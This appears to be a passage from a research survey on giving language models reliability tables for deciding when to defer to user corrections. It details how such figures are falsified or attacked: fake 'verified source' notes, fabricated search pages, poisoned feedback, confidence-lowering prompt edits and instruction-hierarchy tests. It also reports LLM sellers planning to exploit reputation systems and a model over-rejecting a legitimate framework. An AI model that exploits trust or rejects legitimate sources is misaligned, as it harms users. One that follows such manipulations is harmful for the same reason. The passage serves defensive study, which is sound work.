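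Existing measurements suggest that the harm from a change of subject ranges from very slight to serious. *LLM Router* (2026) trained six routers on science and engineering questions and tested them on the humanities and social sciences. They scored 0.4 to 5.7 points lower than the same routers trained on the full range of subjects. A change of subject is likely to harm an accuracy table more, because the table's percentages must stay accurate, while a router works as long as the order of the models stays the same.

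Some changes come without notice. For these, Samani and Atkeson suggest giving older outcomes less weight. The operator can apply the same kind of discount factor *γ* that described the models' handling of coin flips. A record kept like this for a long time is about as noisy as one based on

(1 + *γ*)/(1 − *γ*)

equally weighted questions. With *γ* at 0.9, the record forgets almost 90% of its past within 20 questions, but it is as noisy as a record of 19. With *γ* at 0.99, it is as steady as a record of 199 questions, but after 100 new ones the old evidence still has more than a third of the weight. No value makes a record both quick to change and precise, so scheduled tests after known changes remain necessary.

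### Outcomes that nobody sees

Unchecked answers can distort a record even if the operator updates it every day. Samani and Atkeson describe how a low estimate can persist because a system that rarely uses a model with a poor record would not detect an improvement. If a program diverts every local-tax question to a person because that row shows 38%, the figure will stay there even after a model update that would have raised it to 62%.

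The answers that get checked are also unrepresentative. In the earlier example, the model gave 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, and users objected to 45 right answers and 60 wrong ones. Suppose the operator checks all 105 challenged answers and a random fifth of the other 895. It will find 45 right answers in the first group and about 171 out of 179 in the second. Together that is 216 right out of 284, or 76%, although the model's accuracy is 90%.

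Propensity weighting corrects this by weighting each outcome by one over the probability that the operator would check it. Each challenged answer counts once, and each randomly checked answer counts five times, because the operator checks one in five of those. The total is then 45 + 855 = 900 right out of 1,000. This works only if the operator knows those probabilities and none of them is zero. If it never checks unchallenged answers, no weighting can recover the 90%.

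*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) tests how well a system can track a source whose reliability changes while the system is working. A program classified a series of images and could hand any of them to a human expert. The experts were simulated, and their accuracy rose and fell over 50 images as that of three real annotators had. One version of the program ignored time. Another used a small neural network that had learned each expert's usual pattern and also received the outcomes of the images the program had handed over.

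Tracking the expert raised the whole system's accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7% for the annotator whose accuracy fell most sharply, and by 2.2 and 0.9 points for the other two. Most of the gain came from knowing the usual pattern, since withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers lowered the system's accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when an expert suddenly did worse than the pattern predicted, but the largest reported gain was only 0.58 points, when the expert's accuracy temporarily dropped by 15 points.

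This is encouraging for estimating the user's reliability in a dispute with the model, since people's accuracy varies over a day. In one study that Mou and colleagues cite, 197 radiologists correctly cleared 83% of healthy mammograms in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. An operator whose users are employees on long shifts could learn such a pattern and adjust its estimate of their accuracy. A model's accuracy tends to change abruptly when its developer releases an update, rather than follow a daily curve. The operator therefore has no pattern to learn in advance and has to rely on feedback, which contributed much less in these experiments.

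Mou and colleagues also face the problem of unseen outcomes, because their system observes the expert's accuracy only on cases it hands over. If it rarely hands over cases, it cannot detect that the expert's accuracy has recovered. They suggest handing over an occasional case solely to gather evidence. For an accuracy table, that would mean letting the model answer a few questions in its weak domains and having a person check the answers before users see them.

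### Whether a model notices a bad entry

If an outdated row reaches the model, the last safeguard is the model itself. The closest evidence comes from the rest of *What Can't Jev Decide?*, which tests whether models rely on a summary that the text in front of them contradicts. TypeSafe AI built Jev to make quick choices inside larger systems, not as a chat model. It reads a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option in about 0.2 seconds, without writing anything first.

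Yang and colleagues gave Jev a log of several people joining and leaving projects, and asked which projects one of them belonged to at the end. Some versions also included a one-line summary of the answer. Jev always answered correctly when the summary was correct. When the summary left out the person's last change, Jev chose the outdated answer in 61% to 100% of the items that offered it, depending on the length of the log and the number of changes. The rate averaged 68% in the shortest logs and 93% in the longest.

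Following the summary makes some sense, because without one Jev got only 53% to 80% of the answers right when the person had changed projects 16 times. But Jev was poor at checking a summary, even when asked to do only that. It accepted 91% of the correct summaries but rejected only 62% of the stale ones.

An operator also can't count on low confidence to show that a row is out of date. On questions without a summary, Jev was usually less confident when it was wrong, with an AUROC of 0.83. On questions with a stale summary, the AUROC was 0.53, close to chance. Similar models that were trained to hand difficult questions to a stronger model handed over between 3% and 9% of the errors they inherited from stale summaries, up from zero before the training.

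Models that write out their reasoning do much better. In logs of up to 8,000 tokens, Qwen3.8-27B rejected 95% of stale summaries when it reasoned first and 74% when it had to answer at once. But errors are harder to notice when the model isn't asked to look for them. When given a stale summary and asked an ordinary question, the model was right 83% of the time with reasoning and 42% without. With reasoning and a correct summary, it was right 100% of the time.

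The result applies only partly to accuracy tables. Most current chat models can reason before they reply, so Jev's figures are probably too pessimistic for them. A stale summary also contains a wrong answer, while a stale percentage only changes a model's confidence in its own answer. But the test was easier than the real situation in one respect, because the log contained everything needed to expose the bad summary, whereas a model given "history: 94%" has no graded answers to check it against.

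The model can use evidence from the conversation to judge whether a statistic is out of date. Suppose its record lists 94% accuracy on history questions, but there is a 5% chance that this figure is badly out of date and the true accuracy is 50%. If reliable sources then show that three history answers in a row were wrong, the chance that the figure is out of date rises to about 97%, because a model with 94% accuracy would make three independent errors in a row only about once in 4,600 attempts. The evidence would be weaker if all three questions concerned the same obscure treaty, or if the only sign of error was that the user objected. No published experiment seems to have tested whether models revise their trust in a stated record in this way.

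An operator can store the versions of the model, prompt and classifier with each row of the table and have a program remove the row whenever one of them changes, rather than rely on the model to handle outdated figures. Until someone measures the domain again, the model would respond to objections there as it does without a table. According to the evidence on logic puzzles, it already yields more often where it is weak.

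## False or manipulated reliability figures

Anyone who wants to change a model's answers has a reason to falsify its reliability figures. The model yields too readily if the figures are too low and refuses correction if they are too high.

If a user answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a false accuracy figure can mislead even a model that applies its figures correctly. A model that is right 90% of the time but is told 60% will defer to the user whenever they disagree. It will then be right in 21% of disagreements, instead of the 79% it would get by keeping its own answer. A model that is right 60% of the time but is told 90% will always keep its own answer and be right in 39% of disagreements, instead of the 61% it would get by deferring.

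| Who falsifies | Where the false figure enters | What they gain |
|---|---|---|
| A user | The user's own message | A model that yields to them |
| The author of a web page or tool | Search results or tool output | A model that drops its answer for theirs |
| Someone who supplies feedback | The record behind the table | Either kind of error |
| A source with a good record | Its later answers | A model that keeps following it |
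| The operator | The standing instructions | A model that seems reliable and that users can't correct |

### Claims made in the conversation

The simplest falsification is a sentence from the user such as "You get most history questions wrong." This takes no effort to write, so without evidence the model should give it little more weight than the objection it comes with.

A claim can be more persuasive when it is attributed to an authority. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and added a note to the prompt saying, with nothing to back it up, that a "verified source" supported a wrong answer. In seven of the models, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers they had got right without it. In most of the models, the same wrong answer had less effect when it came from a user who claimed to be an expert. A user who writes "your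 verified accuracy on history is 38%" might therefore have more influence than one who simply objects, especially since models respond to a user's report of a tool result almost as strongly as to the result itself. However, neither finding comes from a test with false accuracy figures.

Training a model to resist users may not protect it from false sources. Kumar and Chopra suppressed the pattern of internal activity in Qwen3.5-27B that accompanied endorsements by a source. Agreement with wrong sources fell by 70 percentage points, but agreement with wrong users fell by only 17. When they suppressed the pattern for users instead, agreement fell by 11 points with wrong sources and 42 with wrong users. This is compatible with the earlier finding that the two behaviours share some but not all of their weights.

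A model can also encounter false ratings through web search. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) put fabricated pages into the search results of 13 models and counted how often each model recommended what the pages promoted. The rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. On average, one page with fake institutional authority succeeded 14% of the time, and several pages that seemed to agree independently succeeded 25%. Adding more distinct sources raised the rate, but repeating the same source did not. A false rating of a model is therefore probably most dangerous when it appears on several seemingly unrelated pages.

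### False outcomes in the record

Someone who can't edit the table may still be able to influence the results behind it, for example by reporting correct answers as mistakes. In *LLM4Trust*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage false ratings can do. Their models read three worked examples and ratings that users of a Bitcoin trading platform had given one another, then predicted whether one user would trust another. The researchers then falsified part of this input.

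The next table shows the effect on DeepSeek-V3, which scored about 61 out of 100 without an attack. The score gives the rare cases of distrust as much weight as the common cases of trust. The last column shows how many points the researchers recovered with a defence that adds examples of attacks to the prompt, filters ratings by date and corrects inconsistent ones.

| What the researchers falsified | Points lost | Points recovered |
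|---|---|---|
| 30% of the ratings | 10.8 | 3.3 |
| 30% of the ratings, with the false ones dated as recent | 22.3 | 14.7 |
| The answers in the three worked examples | 35.7 | 29.1 |

Making the false ratings look recent doubled the damage, because the models relied mostly on the latest interactions. The three false examples did the most harm. An operator that shows a model a few graded answers instead of a percentage should therefore protect them at least as carefully as it would a percentage. All the attacked models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may detect more of the inconsistencies.

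A program that favours recent results has the same weakness. Suppose someone adds ten false failures to a record that stands at 94%. If the record is a plain count of 376 right answers out of 400, it falls to 92%. If it discounts old results, it falls to 85% with a discount factor *γ* of 0.99, and to 33% with a *γ* of 0.9.

Fake feedback is already common where ratings are public. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a blockchain standard for registering and rating AI agents. On Ethereum, 81% of the valid agents that offered a service had ratings that the researchers flagged as coming from fake identities. Among the agents that also had unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ratings lowered the median score by 15.9 points. *MiniRep* (2026), a paper on reputation among debating models, notes that such registries rarely tie feedback to verifiable interactions. An operator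 can better protect its own record by accepting an outcome only if it matches a logged conversation and somebody has checked the answer.

### Good records built to be abused

An accurate reliability record can still mislead if the source changes its behaviour. In *Agent-centric Information Access*, Kanoulas, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025) imagine a search system that chooses among many specialised models by their reputation. A malicious provider could offer a model that answers well until the system treats it as an expert, then mixes in false answers that serve the provider's interests. Several such models could also cite one another to raise their reputations.

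When a source with a long record turns bad, its overall accuracy falls slowly. A source that has been right 400 times out of 400 can give 44 wrong answers in a row before its overall accuracy falls below 90%. If the record discounts old results with a *γ* of 0.9, two wrong answers in a row bring the figure down to 81%. Fast discounting therefore protects well against a source that turns bad, but poorly against false feedback. An operator that expects both problems needs to verify outcomes, since no value of *γ* protects against both.

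Even a record that updates quickly won't help much if the source lies only when the stakes are high. Language models seem able to find such weaknesses without instruction. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), models played sellers in a simulated market where buyers relied on reputation. The researchers detected an intent to exploit the early period, before buyers' monitoring had matured, at a rate of 43%. The rate was 23% for exploiting differences in transaction value and 16% for exploiting the delay before a reputation reflects the seller's behavior.

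Users can also build a record of reliability. Someone who accurately corrects a model on two easy dates gives it a reason to accept a third correction. But the third could be a false claim about a drug dose, and the user's accuracy on dates is poor evidence for that claim. *AgentReputation* (2026) proposes keeping separate reputations for different kinds of task, so that skill at debugging, for instance, doesn't count as skill at security auditing.

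Separate records are smaller, however, and so easier to falsify. If a record shows 18 right answers out of 20, adding ten false failures lowers its score from 90% to 60%. The usual remedy for small samples is to pull each score towards a broader average, and *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) treats this as a security setting as well. If the pull is applied by adding 20 imaginary questions, 18 of them answered correctly, the same ten failures lower the score only to 72%.

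### Operators who overstate the figures

An operator can inflate the reliability figures it gives a model by inventing numbers or by testing the model on easy questions. The operator benefits because its product sounds confident, but users lose the ability to correct mistakes. An operator that prefers agreeable replies could understate the figures instead.

*When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* cites a related test by Prakash in which choosing among models by their claims about their own quality did worse than choosing at random. Prakash proposes attestation, in which the protocol connecting the models certifies their identities and the terms on which they delegate work. Attestation establishes who made a claim but not whether it is true. To verify an accuracy table, an outside auditor would have to grade some of the answers.

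### Attacks on the model's confidence

A model should combine its reliability figures with its confidence in the particular answer, so an attacker may be able to target that confidence instead of the figures. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) searched for small changes to a prompt that would lower the confidence a model states. They mainly tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, both now old.

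Substituting synonyms in the question lowered stated confidence by about 6 percentage points on average and changed 22% of the answers that had been right. The strongest attacks cut average confidence by up to 30%. Tampering with the system prompt was more effective than tampering with the question, and a single altered system prompt affects every later user. Most of the defences Obadinma and Zhu tried failed or made matters worse.

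A small drop in confidence can matter if the operator keeps separate figures for confident and hesitant answers. In the earlier history example, an answer that sounded certain had a 95% chance of being right. By the same arithmetic, a hesitant one has a 75% chance. If a user who is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question disagrees, the model should keep its confident answer but defer to the user on a hesitant one. An attacker can therefore get the model to abandon its answer just by making it sound hesitant, without falsifying any number in the table.

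### Whether operator text prevails over the user

Operators can defend against false claims in the conversation by keeping the figures in a part of the context that only they can write, and having the model ignore accuracy figures from anywhere else. This depends on how reliably the model ranks operator text above user text. Developers train models to do this, and *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that OpenAI researchers built for such training.

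The broadest test of 2026 is by McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, who gave 32 model configurations conflicting instructions. On average, the models kept to the system prompt against a user's contrary request 84.6% of the time. They kept to the user's task against instructions hidden in tool output 69.6% of the time. The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | System prompt over user | User over tool output |
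|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (medium reasoning) | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (reasoning) | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |

In a matched set of direct requests to break a rule, the rule held 78.3% of the time when the system prompt stated it plainly, and 93.2% of the time when the wording was stricter and included an instruction to ignore attempts to override it. If the same rates applied to accuracy tables, a user who told the model to disregard its table would succeed about once in five attempts with the plain prompt and once in 15 with the stricter one.

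Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, found that operator text was much weaker in some open models. They gave 14 models incompatible instructions, such as two different names for the same field, and varied only where each instruction appeared. In most conflicts, every Qwen model followed later instructions over an operator's instruction at the start, while OpenAI's open gpt-oss models followed the developer's instruction. The special status of the system message sometimes seemed to weaken an instruction. In tasks about choosing tools and writing files, models followed a policy placed first 6 to 49 percentage points less often when it was in the system message than when it was labelled text in a user message.

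The two studies differ partly because McCauley and colleagues mostly tested prohibitions and included the leading closed models. A prohibition may be easier to maintain than an instruction to choose one of two equally ordinary options. For the Qwen models, where later text has the advantage, an operator might try putting the relevant row after the user's message. However, Qwen 3.5's message format allows a system message only at the start, so the row would have to go in a user message or tool output, where anyone who can write to those channels could imitate it.

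Neither study involved a dispute about a fact. Suppose the table lists 94% for history and a user replies, "That figure is wrong. You miss most of these." The operator has the authority to tell the model, "Use only the accuracy figures in this message," and the evidence above suggests that strong models would usually comply. But the model should believe the 94% only because the operator graded 400 answers and the user has presumably graded none. Reliable evidence of recent errors should still make the model doubt the figure, whoever wrote it. A prompt that forbids this would make the model rely on an outdated figure as much as on an accurate one. It would be better to let the model report the dispute to the operator and use the evidence to reconsider the disputed answer.

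The operator can't count on the reply to show which figure the model used. Laddha and colleagues found that at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged. Having another model grade the replies is also risky. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), which tests models as judges, found that they tend to prefer replies that follow the user and violate the system prompt. Most judges did significantly worse than random guessing on examples drawn from a benchmark full of such conflicts. An operator who used one of these judges to check whether a model sticks to its reliability table could end up giving higher grades to replies that depart from it.

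### Checks outside the model

Provenance, a statement of where a figure came from, is useful only if software checks it. The "verified source" experiment shows that a written label can persuade a model even when nothing has been verified. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of security for AI agents, recommends labelling sources and attaching integrity tags where data enter the system. A program could then confirm that a table came from the operator's own store and that nobody had altered it since. AgentReputation goes further by separating the software that calculates reputations from the agents that do the work, and by using tamper-proof storage. None of these measures detects a figure that was already false when it was stored.

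Fresh tests can detect large falsehoods of that kind. If a row lists 94% and a new random sample has 40 right answers out of 50, the row is almost certainly wrong, because a model with 94% accuracy would do that badly less than once in 1,000 samples. The same test would rarely reveal that someone had raised a figure from 90% to 94%, since the expected numbers of right answers are 45 and 47. The tests need to look like ordinary questions, because a source that recognizes them can protect its reputation by answering only the tests honestly.

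Another defence is to cap how far one figure can move a decision. Suppose the model's confidence alone gives its answer an 80% chance of being right, or odds of 4 to 1, and a program lets the accuracy record multiply or divide those odds by at most three. However wrong a figure is, the estimate then stays between 57% and 92%. But the cap also limits the effect of true figures. If the model is overconfident about tax and its recorded accuracy of 38% is correct, the estimate still can't fall below 57%, and the model will defend many answers it should give up. Kanoulas and colleagues describe the same trade-off for caps on how often a system may consult one source, because the cap makes the answers worse if that source is the best.

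Applying the reliability figure in code, as BaRe-Mem's consultation rule did, gives the strongest protection against claims about accuracy from users or web pages, because the program never reads those claims. A user can still affect the program indirectly, since the wording of a question or a pasted document may change which row the classifier selects. The program also applies a falsified record the same way as a true one, so it does not protect against fake feedback or a dishonest operator.

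### The cost of distrusting every figure

Telling the model to distrust all accuracy figures would be simpler, but it would remove the benefit of the true ones and might make the model harder to correct in other ways too. Shapira and colleagues' warnings about users' opinions also made models accept trustworthy sources less often.

Chen and colleagues found a similar problem in Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that had resisted every fabricated page. In a separate test about add-ons for AI agents, it rejected OpenClaw, a real agent framework, in 8 of 10 cases where nobody had tampered with the search results. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake, accepting fabricated add-ons in 17 of 18 cases. A low rate of successful attacks may come from good judgement or from rejecting too much. An operator has to test with true figures as well as false ones to find out which.

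Access controls can avoid much of this trade-off by sorting sources before the model reads anything. A program can take the reliability table only from the operator's store and mark everything else as unverified. The model can then rely on the table without judging whether each percentage in the conversation is genuine.

Sorting figures by origin can also cause errors. If a user pastes a genuine audit showing that the model's tax answers have become much worse, the program will mark the audit as unverified, even though the audit is more accurate than the operator's table. The model should still be able to read the audit and pass it to the operator, who can grade a new sample and correct the table's row on tax.
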